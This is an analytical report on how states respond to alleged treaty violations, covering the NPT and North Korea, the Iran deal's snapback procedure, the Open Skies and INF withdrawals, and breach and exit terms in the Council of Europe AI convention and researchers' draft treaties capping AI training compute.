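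The 2004 panel's proposal for an immediate check was better suited to the problem because it would have put inspectors to work during the notice period. North Korea had kept the disputed sites closed throughout its first notice period and claimed that its second lasted one day. But the inspectors would have needed the Security Council to order North Korea to admit them, and China's position in 1993 and 2003 suggests that the Council would not have done so.

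The major powers were also unwilling to weaken their own right to leave. The American delegate told the 2005 conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", though the United States also wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice. Bunn and Timerbaev thought the delegate's statement was inconsistent with what the United States had said when it negotiated Article X. Russia favoured political measures to make states take more responsibility for a decision to withdraw, but opposed revising the treaty.

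An amendment would have been very difficult anyway. It needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board, and it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep withdrawal easy could decline to ratify. The proposals therefore took the form of declarations for a review conference to adopt or guidance for the Security Council, and the conferences never adopted them.

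### The 2026 review conference

North Korea's place in the treaty came up again at the review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The first draft of the outcome document expressed concern that North Korea's weapons programmes undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, left that sentence out of the next draft, and several delegations asked him to restore it.

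At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the draft text to keep a call for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia objected that "this issue is closed" and that Iran supported Russia. During the conference, North Korea's ambassador to the UN said that the country's status as a nuclear-armed nation "will remain unchanged by external rhetoric". The final draft did not mention North Korea. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the omission, apparently a concession to Russia, made Japan and South Korea very unhappy.

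Despite the concession, Viet never put the document to a decision, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, so the parties again adopted no principles on withdrawal. The next one is due in 2031.

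## Iran and the snapback procedure, 2018–2025

In 2015 Iran, six other governments and the European Union concluded a nuclear deal that specified how to respond to a violation. A participant that accused Iran of serious non-performance could bring back UN sanctions in about two months, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Diplomats called this procedure snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 without using snapback, then tried to use it in 2020 and failed. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025.

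The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a political commitment, not a treaty, so Article 60 did not govern it directly. Iran promised, among other things, not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent for fifteen years (weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent), and the other participants promised to lift sanctions. The binding rules were in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which the UN Security Council adopted six days after the negotiators finished.

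Russia and China later claimed that the deal itself was binding because the Council had endorsed it and attached it to the resolution. The *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (2025) from Russia's UN mission therefore describes the American exit, together with later European failures, as a "material breach" of the resolution. The resolution's wording does not support the claim that the deal was binding, because the Council "decides" when sanctions end and return but only "endorses" the deal and "urges" its implementation. A Council resolution is also not a treaty, so Article 60 would not apply to a breach of one.

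### From complaint to sanctions

A participant with a complaint first referred it to the Joint Commission, which included all the participants. The Commission had 15 days to resolve it, and the foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. The participants could extend either period by consensus. Either side in the dispute could also ask for an Advisory Board, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. The Board had three members, one from each side and one independent, and 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Commission then had up to five days to consider that opinion.

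If the complainant was still dissatisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. The Council then had 30 days from the notice to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, six earlier resolutions against Iran would apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complainant could prevent this by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue.

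A permanent member of the Security Council can normally protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, the only resolution to veto was the one that would keep sanctions lifted, so a Russian or Chinese veto would have hastened their return. The United States, Britain or France could each ensure that sanctions returned by vetoing it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes snapback as a mechanism that opponents of sanctions cannot veto.

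The procedure could take as little as 65 days, compared with about two and a half years for a contested claim under the Vienna Convention. It was quick partly because nobody had to establish that Iran had violated the deal. The resolution required only that the complainant "believes" there is significant non-performance. In that respect snapback was closer to a self-judging withdrawal clause than to Article 60, although the complainant had to make its accusation openly and describe its efforts to settle the dispute.

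The procedure is poor evidence of what nuclear powers would accept between themselves. The Council had imposed these sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, with the support of all five permanent members, and Iran accepted the risk of their return to get them lifted. The United States, Russia and China are under no UN sanctions that could snap back, and each can veto new ones. One of them could in theory agree in advance to automatic penalties against itself, but it would have far less reason to do so than Iran had. The Council also stated in the resolution that the deal's terms should not set a precedent for other states.

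### The American exit and the attempt of 2020

In May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would no longer participate in the deal and would reimpose its own sanctions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The deal had no withdrawal clause, and the United States did not first take a complaint through its dispute procedure.

The United States could probably have restored the UN sanctions in 2018. Nobody then doubted that it was a participant in the nuclear deal, and it could have vetoed any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. But it would have had to accuse Iran of significant non-performance, and even its European allies date Iran's failures only from 2019. Trump avoided making that case by leaving the deal.

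Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after a year of American sanctions. In August 2020 the United States notified the Security Council of Iran's non-performance and said it was starting snapback. It relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". It argued that it could not have lost a right under a binding resolution by leaving a political arrangement.

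A memorandum published by Just Security (2020) replied that the United States had ended its participation and so was no longer a participant. Most of the other Council members took the same view, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

The American argument had some basis in the text, because the resolution has no rule for removing a state from its list of participants. But the list identifies the states that were taking part in 2015, and "participant" does not naturally describe a government that has announced it no longer participates. The American reading would also have let a state abandon the deal and still punish Iran for doing the same, contrary to the principle that a state's own breach weakens its claim.

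No court ruled on whether the United States could use the procedure after leaving, but the Council members' response is good evidence that a state can lose access to a breach procedure by leaving, even if the text does not say so. If the United States had used the procedure before leaving, it would have avoided the argument about standing. Once it had left, UN sanctions could return only if another participant asked for them.

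### The European notice of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, stayed in the deal. On 14 January 2020 they referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission, and the European Union's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the commission's work, acknowledged the referral the same day. The participants agreed to take more time and on 4 February extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. Negotiations in 2021 and 2022 failed to bring both Iran and the United States back into compliance.

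The snapback provisions were due to expire on 18 October 2025. In June that year, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In July, the E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. The E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) states that Iran had not satisfactorily met these conditions, and on 28 August the three governments sent their notice.

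The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), the snapback notice, relies almost entirely on IAEA reports. The agency reported in May 2025 that Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Iran had also resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal prohibited it, and had stopped allowing the monitoring it had agreed to in 2015. The IAEA had published the main facts and Iran had announced that it was abandoning the limits, whereas the accusation against Russia's 9M729 missile had depended on secret intelligence.

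Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes, but the Council did not adopt it. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine of its fifteen members voted against. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

### The objections and the European reply

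Russia, China and Iran argued that the notice had no legal effect, mainly because the E3 had never completed the dispute procedure. China's UN mission's *Letter dated 19 August 2025* (2025) states that the Joint Commission never decided to activate the procedure. Russia added that the deal did not specify how a complaint started, which days counted or how a complaint moved from one stage to the next, and that the participants had to settle these points by consensus before anyone could use the procedure.

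The E3 replied that their January 2020 referral had started the procedure and that the Commission had since met repeatedly, including at ministerial level. In their letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) said these efforts had lasted far longer than the deal required.

The European position is stronger. Under the deal a participant could refer a complaint without the Commission's approval, and the Russian reading would have let Iran block any case against itself. Russia's argument is also inconsistent, because in the same letter it claims that Iran had "exhausted all recourses" under this procedure before it stopped performing. If nobody could start the procedure, Iran could not have exhausted it. (The E3 say that Iran validly used it only in July 2020, which Iran disputes.)

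A better objection would have been that the participants had extended the first stage of the dispute procedure indefinitely and never formally closed it. It would probably still have failed, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the procedure and does not make completing it a condition of a valid notice. The deal did require a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the E3 devoted a long section of their notice to those efforts. They did not mention an opinion from the Advisory Board, the only body in the procedure with an independent member.

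The three states also argued that the E3 had lost their standing by violating the deal themselves. The E3 had refused to lift further sanctions on 18 October 2023, when the deal's timetable required it, and in Russia's view had gone along with American sanctions since 2018. China, Iran and Russia (2025) concluded in a joint letter of October 2025 that the E3 could not invoke provisions they had stopped performing.

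The E3 claimed in their notice to have "consistently upheld" their commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the decision of October 2023. But this objection is much weaker against the E3 than against the United States. The E3 had never left the deal and had kept sanctions off for more than four years while Iran exceeded its limits. Iran's violations began in 2019, so the E3's refusal in 2023 cannot have caused them.

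The American exit very probably caused Iran to stop performing, and this was the most persuasive part of the case against snapback. In its letter, China calls it unfair to punish Iran while ignoring the American failure to perform. The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and the deal records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing. So Iran had a respectable argument that it was entitled to respond. Under the resolution, however, snapback does not depend on why a state stopped performing or who stopped first. The E3 could therefore hold Iran to the deal even though the United States had deprived Iran of much of what it was promised in return.

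In a second joint letter, China, Iran and Russia (2025) declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) replies that snapback had already cancelled the expiry date. That reply follows from the resolution if the snapback notice was valid, so it adds nothing to the earlier arguments.

The UN Secretariat treated the notice as valid. It told all member states that the sanctions were back in force and put the lists of sanctioned people and companies online again. The UN had taken no such steps in 2020, so even an automatic procedure depended on UN officials and other governments accepting that the state that started it was entitled to do so.

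### Sanctions and inspections since September 2025

The restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, prohibit arms deals and require Iran to suspend enrichment. They have no expiry date. Russia pointed out before the notice that Resolution 2231 offers no way to lift them a second time, so the Council would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

Although Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return, they could obstruct enforcement. Snapback authorised a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal, which had eleven votes in favour, to renew the panel's mandate, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports. Russia told the Council there was no legal basis even for holding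 the meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

Snapback did not bring the inspectors back. Iran had kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025, more than two months before the European notice, so the renewed sanctions did not cause the loss of access. They may have made Iran less willing to restore it, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the fighting. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities.

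In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum setting out the principles of a settlement, and the IAEA expected to return (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). American officials said Iran had agreed to invite the inspectors. Within days an Iranian diplomat said they could visit the nuclear sites only after a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026).

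The IAEA's Board voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). Iran's duty to admit inspectors comes from its safeguards agreement under the NPT, so it survived the collapse of the 2015 deal. But by August 2025, Iranian officials had threatened to leave the NPT, which would end that duty.

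By November 2026 the IAEA knew much less about Iran's programme than it had when the E3 prepared their case. It could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it had estimated at 440.9 kg. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began in June 2025, but the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the previous quarter its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

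The United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (PressTV (2026), in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). The week before, Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats.

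## Why states choose withdrawal over breach procedures

The table compares the main disputes. It includes the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let one another's unarmed observation aircraft fly over their territory.

| Treaty or deal, and year | Who acted, and how | Finding before the act | Time from accusation to legal act | Violation corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube dams, 1992 | Hungary terminates, partly for breach | None; the Court later rejected the claim | Six months from the start of work on Variant C | No |
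| ABM, 1983–1989 | US stays in and threatens to declare a material breach | American findings only | No legal act; five years to the first formal warning | Yes |
| NPT, 1993 | North Korea, the accused state, gives notice of withdrawal | IAEA Board had backed the inspectors; its non-compliance finding came later | About a month from the inspection request | No |
| ABM, 2001 | US withdraws | None | No accusation | No violation alleged |
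| CFE, 2007 | Russia suspends without claiming a material breach | None | No breach claim | No violation alleged |
| CFE, 2011 | NATO states take countermeasures | Their own view only | Nearly four years | No |
| Open Skies, 2012 | Georgia takes a countermeasure | Its own view only | About a year from Russia's first refusals | No |
| Iran deal, 2018 | US leaves without using snapback | None | No formal complaint | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
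| INF, 2019 | US suspends for breach and gives notice of withdrawal | American finding, endorsed by NATO | Five years and nine months | No |
| Open Skies, 2020 | US restricts Russian flights, then withdraws | American findings | About three years from the accusation of June 2017 | No |
| New START, 2023 | Russia suspends, claiming breach and changed circumstances | None | Unclear; Russia called the violation long-standing | US denied any violation |
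| New START, 2023 | US takes countermeasures | American finding | Two months | No |
| Iran deal, 2025 | Britain, France and Germany use snapback | IAEA reports on the facts | Five years and seven months | No |

The Soviet Union was the only accused state to correct its violation, which it did by demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar. In that dispute, the United States neither withdrew from the treaty nor declared a material breach. The accuser withdrew from three agreements: the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies. The United States under President Donald Trump made all three withdrawals, so the explanation may lie partly with one administration.

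### The Open Skies withdrawal

The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. By October 2019 its members had made 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The flights gave the United States little information that it could not get from its satellites, but most of its allies had no such satellites.

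From 2011, Russia refused observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty within ten kilometres of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. The treaty prohibits flights that close to the border of a non-member, and Russia argued that the two regions were non-members. Every other party considered them part of Georgia. In April 2012, Georgia closed its airspace to Russian observation flights as a countermeasure. Russia called the closure "a clear and gross violation" (Xiouri 2021, *The Treaty on Open Skies in the Face of Withdrawals*).

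The United States also tried restrictions first. In June 2017 it accused Russia of violating the treaty by limiting flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and then moved to limit Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States also closed two air bases that Russian missions had used. American officials said they would lift the restrictions if Russia complied, according to RFE/RL (2017), so the measures worked much like countermeasures. Russia responded by planning further restrictions. From January 2018 it would reduce the number of air bases from which American flights could start, The Moscow Times (2017) reported.

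The Open Skies Treaty's consultative commission resolved some of the American complaints, but in 2019 Russia refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise (Galbraith (2020), in *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*). On 22 May 2020 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The exit clause did not require a reason, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russian violations and said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The United States also cited the threat to its security from Russia's use of the treaty, according to *Crocodile tears* (2020), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

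Two members of Congress, Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, objected that a recent law required the president to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty (JURIST's *Trump administration withdrawing from open skies surveillance treaty* (2020)). Twelve EU governments issued a statement of regret. The withdrawal still took effect on 22 November.

Russia then asked the remaining members for legal guarantees that they would allow flights over American bases in Europe and would not pass their data to the United States. They replied that the treaty already covered the matter. The new American administration announced that it would not return to the treaty. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2021 and left that December.

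The United States had a respectable case for material breach but never made it. The treaty's purpose is to open each member's whole territory to observation, so the rules on access are very probably essential to it. American officials said instead that Russia had "fatally undermined the very intent of the Treaty". Xiouri compares this with a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that some American actions had undermined the "whole spirit" of a friendship treaty with Nicaragua. But the judges also distinguished unfriendly acts from acts that defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and Article 60 requires the violation of a particular provision.

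### Proof and secrecy

A government that withdraws does not have to prove a violation or reveal its sources. The American exit from the Iran deal fits this explanation, because Trump could leave without making the accusation against Iran that snapback would have required.

The need to protect intelligence does not explain the US withdrawals from the INF and Open Skies treaties. In the INF case, the United States could claim a material breach without publishing the dates or exact distances of the Russian test flights, because nobody had the power to demand them. Under Open Skies, Russia refused flights openly and gave legal arguments for some of its refusals, so the United States had little intelligence to protect. Secrecy would probably matter more if a treaty had a tribunal that could demand the evidence.

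### Courts and the cooperation of other states

No court can easily overturn a withdrawal under a self-judging clause, and Open Skies set no condition for a court to judge. North Korea's first notice fits this explanation best. The country faced an outside body that could make findings against it, and it announced its withdrawal during the month it had to admit inspectors. In most arms control disputes, though, no court can hear the breach claim either. Russia suspended New START on poor legal grounds, and no tribunal examined them.

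A more important reason is that a withdrawal takes effect without anyone else's help. The American attempt to use snapback in 2020 failed, without any court ruling, because other governments and UN officials had to act on it and did not. By contrast, the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect when the six-month notice period ended, even though US allies regretted it.

Withdrawal also offers some protection against retaliation. Helfer points out that states may legally respond to a breach by withholding performance, but not to a withdrawal that follows the treaty's own terms. A state that suspends a treaty on a doubtful breach claim has less protection. After Russia suspended New START, the United States withheld data from Russia and called this a countermeasure.

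### The unanimity rule

Termination for breach was not a realistic option under Open Skies. The treaty had 34 members, so the United States would have needed the agreement of 32 others, including Belarus and the twelve EU governments that regretted its departure. Acting alone, the United States could only have suspended the treaty. Xiouri presumes that neither the United States nor Georgia wanted suspension.

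The unanimity rule does not explain the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because the ABM Treaty had only two parties at the time. If the radar was a material breach, President Ronald Reagan could have terminated the treaty without asking any other government, but almost none of his advisers wanted to. The rule therefore helps explain how a state leaves a treaty once it has decided to go, but does little to explain why it wants to leave or why it does not settle for suspension.

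### Counterclaims

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty supports the idea that states use exit clauses to avoid counterclaims. In 1988 the director of the CIA expected that declaring a material breach would provoke counter-accusations. President George W. Bush later withdrew from the treaty without accusing Russia of anything.

Accusing a state of cheating invites counterclaims whether the accuser then withdraws or invokes material breach, so withdrawal avoids them only if the departing state does not voice its suspicions. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty through its exit clause, and Russia still accused it of breaking the treaty. In the INF dispute, Russia had made most of its complaints about American drones and launchers before the United States first used the words "material breach."

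### Rivals outside the treaty

Withdrawing from the INF Treaty permanently freed the United States to match China's missiles. A suspension would not have done so, because Russia could have ended it by complying.

Five of Russia's neighbours had an even clearer reason to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined the treaty, so it could not have breached it, and Article 60 gave its neighbours no remedy for a threat from outside the treaty. Pihlak (2026) notes in *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses*, a thesis on withdrawals from arms control treaties, that when the five decided to leave in 2025, they said they needed the means to defend themselves in a changed security situation.

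This explanation does not work for the Open Skies Treaty, which did not limit weapons. The burden the United States complained of was Russia's observation flights, and Russia was a party to the treaty.

### Binding the next government

A president who suspends a treaty leaves a successor free to resume it, and still bound by it if the ground for suspension disappears. The Trump administration may have withdrawn from the Open Skies Treaty to prevent this. The withdrawal took effect nineteen days after Trump lost the election to Joe Biden. If Trump had only suspended the treaty, Biden could have restarted the flights in January, but after the withdrawal the United States would have had to rejoin as a new member.

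Beyond the timing, there is little evidence of such a motive for the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Trump as saying there was "a very good chance we'll make a new agreement". Several NATO states suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023 rather than withdrawing, so that it could operate again.

### Why states prefer countermeasures

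The international lawyers Bruno Simma and Christian Tams hold that states prefer countermeasures to the remedies in the law of treaties. One reason, for which *The breach of a treaty* (Xiouri 2021) cites their commentary on Article 60, is that the article's conditions are much stricter than those for countermeasures, especially the need to prove that a breach is material. Xiouri goes further and argues that countermeasures have in effect replaced suspension as a response to breach.

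Georgia's response to Russia shows why a state might withhold performance rather than end a treaty. Georgia could close its airspace to Russian flights while admitting everyone else's, without having to show that access to a ten-kilometre strip was essential to the treaty. It could also readmit Russian aircraft as soon as Russia complied. The NATO states in 2011 and the United States in 2023 also withheld performance from Russia without releasing it from its treaty obligations.

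Greece's defence in 2011 also suggests that governments look for easier routes than Article 60. Besides material breach and countermeasures, Greece relied on a general principle that one party need not perform if the other does not. Simma thought the Court should have firmly rejected this as a separate defence.

States still suspend arms control treaties for breach. Since 2019, the United States, Russia and Belarus have each claimed a breach to suspend a treaty, but none of them has used a breach to terminate one. They wanted to stop performing for as long as they thought necessary, and some of the conduct this would allow, such as building a new missile force, is hard to justify as a countermeasure.

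Instead of invoking Article 60, a government that wants its partner to comply can use countermeasures, and one that no longer wants the treaty can use the exit clause. Suspension for breach appeals mainly to a government that wants to be free of its obligations immediately, or to blame the other side without ending the treaty.

### Which explanations matter most

The best predictor of withdrawal is whether the government still wants the treaty. Reagan's officials had a strong legal case over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but they stayed in the ABM Treaty because they thought it was worth keeping. George W. Bush withdrew from it even though he had no breach to complain of. The Obama and Trump administrations accused Russia of much the same conduct under the INF Treaty, but only Trump's wanted to be free of the treaty's missile ban, and it withdrew. The most convincing specific reason for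 a government to want to leave a treaty is that some of its rivals are not bound by it.

CSIS's *Reflections on INF Withdrawal* concluded from the historical record that the 2019 US withdrawal would have been a poor way to restore Russia's compliance, if that was the main aim. It suggested two other possible goals: matching Russia's missiles and bringing China into arms control.

The next most important reason is that a state can withdraw without other states' cooperation. This explains why a government that has decided to leave uses the exit clause. The failed snapback of 2020 shows what can happen when a government needs that cooperation. The unanimity rule also requires cooperation, but only for terminating treaties with three or more parties.

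The need to prove a breach is a weaker explanation. It probably mattered in the Iran deal in 2018, but it did not stop the United States from claiming a material breach by Russia. The wish to bind the next administration is a plausible reason for leaving Open Skies, but the evidence is mostly the timing. Fear of courts and counterclaims explains the least, because few courts could have heard these disputes and the other parties made counterclaims anyway.

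The European use of snapback in 2025 supports this ranking. Britain, France and Germany wanted to restore UN sanctions on Iran, and they would have lost the power to do so if they had left the nuclear deal. They used the breach procedure because Russia and China could not veto the result. Article 60 offers an injured state much less. It releases that state from its own promises, which is of little value to a government that mainly wants the other side to keep its promises.

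Few arms control treaties provide anything like snapback. Koremenos (2014) argues that negotiators may deliberately leave punishment out of a treaty, and contrasts the NPT, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s, which set them out in great detail. If so, states choose withdrawal partly because the original negotiators agreed on how a party could withdraw but left the response to cheating to general law or politics.

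### How often states leave treaties

Exit clauses are common. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found them in 60 per cent of a sample of mostly bilateral treaties. According to Helfer, an earlier survey of treaties registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971 found them in nearly 90 per cent.

States withdraw from treaties much less often than they join them. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members. Older treaties were more likely to have lost members, with states having left 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

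Many of these departures were uncontroversial. Governments sometimes leave a treaty because it is obsolete or because they have joined its replacement. Governments also use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. Pompeo's offer to reconsider the Open Skies withdrawal resembled this tactic, but Russia did not change its conduct.

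Helfer's count is not enough to establish how often states choose withdrawal over a breach claim, mainly because it covers departures from treaties but not claims of breach. It also excludes treaties between two states, and therefore much of nuclear arms control, as well as threats to withdraw. The underlying records rarely give a state's motive.

### What a few cases can establish

A single case can show that something is possible or disprove a general rule. The INF dispute shows that a state can claim a material breach while keeping most of its evidence secret, and can give notice of withdrawal on the same day. The 2025 snapback shows that governments do not always avoid breach procedures. Open Skies shows that a state may withdraw over violations that its partner commits openly.

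The ranking of motives is less certain because it relies partly on public statements, and governments had reasons to emphasise some motives and hide others. The United States or Russia took most of the steps in the table. Smaller states may behave differently, since they have less power to enforce a claim and more to lose if a treaty collapses. The table also leaves out violations that governments settled quietly, and accusations of breach may work best in those cases.

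The cases also do not prove that staying in a treaty brings the other side back into compliance. The Krasnoyarsk radar is the only success, and it involved a reforming Soviet government and a building too large to hide. Georgia stayed in the Open Skies Treaty and answered Russia with a countermeasure. Nearly ten years later, when Russia left the treaty in December 2021, it had still not opened the strip along the disputed border.

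## Breach and withdrawal terms in draft AI treaties

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The United States and China have begun talks on the risks of advanced AI, but neither government has published terms on breach or exit. Such terms for a treaty limiting frontier AI exist only in researchers' drafts.

### What governments have agreed so far

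One existing treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. It does not limit the training of AI systems or cover national defence.

Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention (withdraw from it) at any time without giving reasons. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no special rule on material breach, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies by default.

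Talk of a US-China accord began with a September 2026 summit in Washington, where President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

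Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As described, the understandings are political commitments, like the Iran deal. If so, Article 60 does not govern them, and either government could abandon them without notice.

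The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with six AI companies, not an agreement between states. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American policy hawks also want an accord with China, but only after the United States has extended its lead to as much as two years.

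### The drafts

The researchers' proposals all limit the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. An early one, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP. States would also have to restrict some AI research and move chip clusters into monitored facilities if they are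 more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Another version of this draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says the drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends terms for ending an agreement but does not include a draft agreement. It assumes a training limit like MIRI's, with the NATO states and China as signatories.

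| Text | Duration | Who decides whether a party has breached it | Notice to leave | Must a departing state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No end date | No special body; the parties negotiate | Three to four months | No |
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | No end date | No special body; the parties negotiate | Six months | Yes |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Unlimited | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Twelve months | No |
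| Book website's version | Unlimited | A council of 15 states, by majority | Twelve months | No |
| Finke's recommendation, 2026 | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Left open | Four months | Left open |

### Who would find a breach

Under Article XI of the MIRI agreement, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, the Executive Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because digital technology develops quickly.

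If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser may ask the Council to adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused party must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Both parties must approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of people approved in advance. Whistleblowers are another source of evidence, and a state that retaliates against one violates the agreement.

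The Council would decide whether a country had violated the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Article XI does not exclude an accused member from the decision. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, as Russia could in the INF Treaty's commission. Each could also use its veto to protect a third country.

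Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this position because no AI agreement can work without them, and they expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence. The technical body must also give both governments everything it receives. Each government would probably form its own view of a suspected violation, whatever the Council decided.

The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has a larger Council and no veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, a conference of all the parties elects ten more members, and each member has one vote. A majority can order an inspection or find a violation, even against the United States or China. This version also makes a violation easier to prove. If a state permits unauthorised AI development above the limits, the treaty presumes that the aim is superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to show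 what the developers intended.

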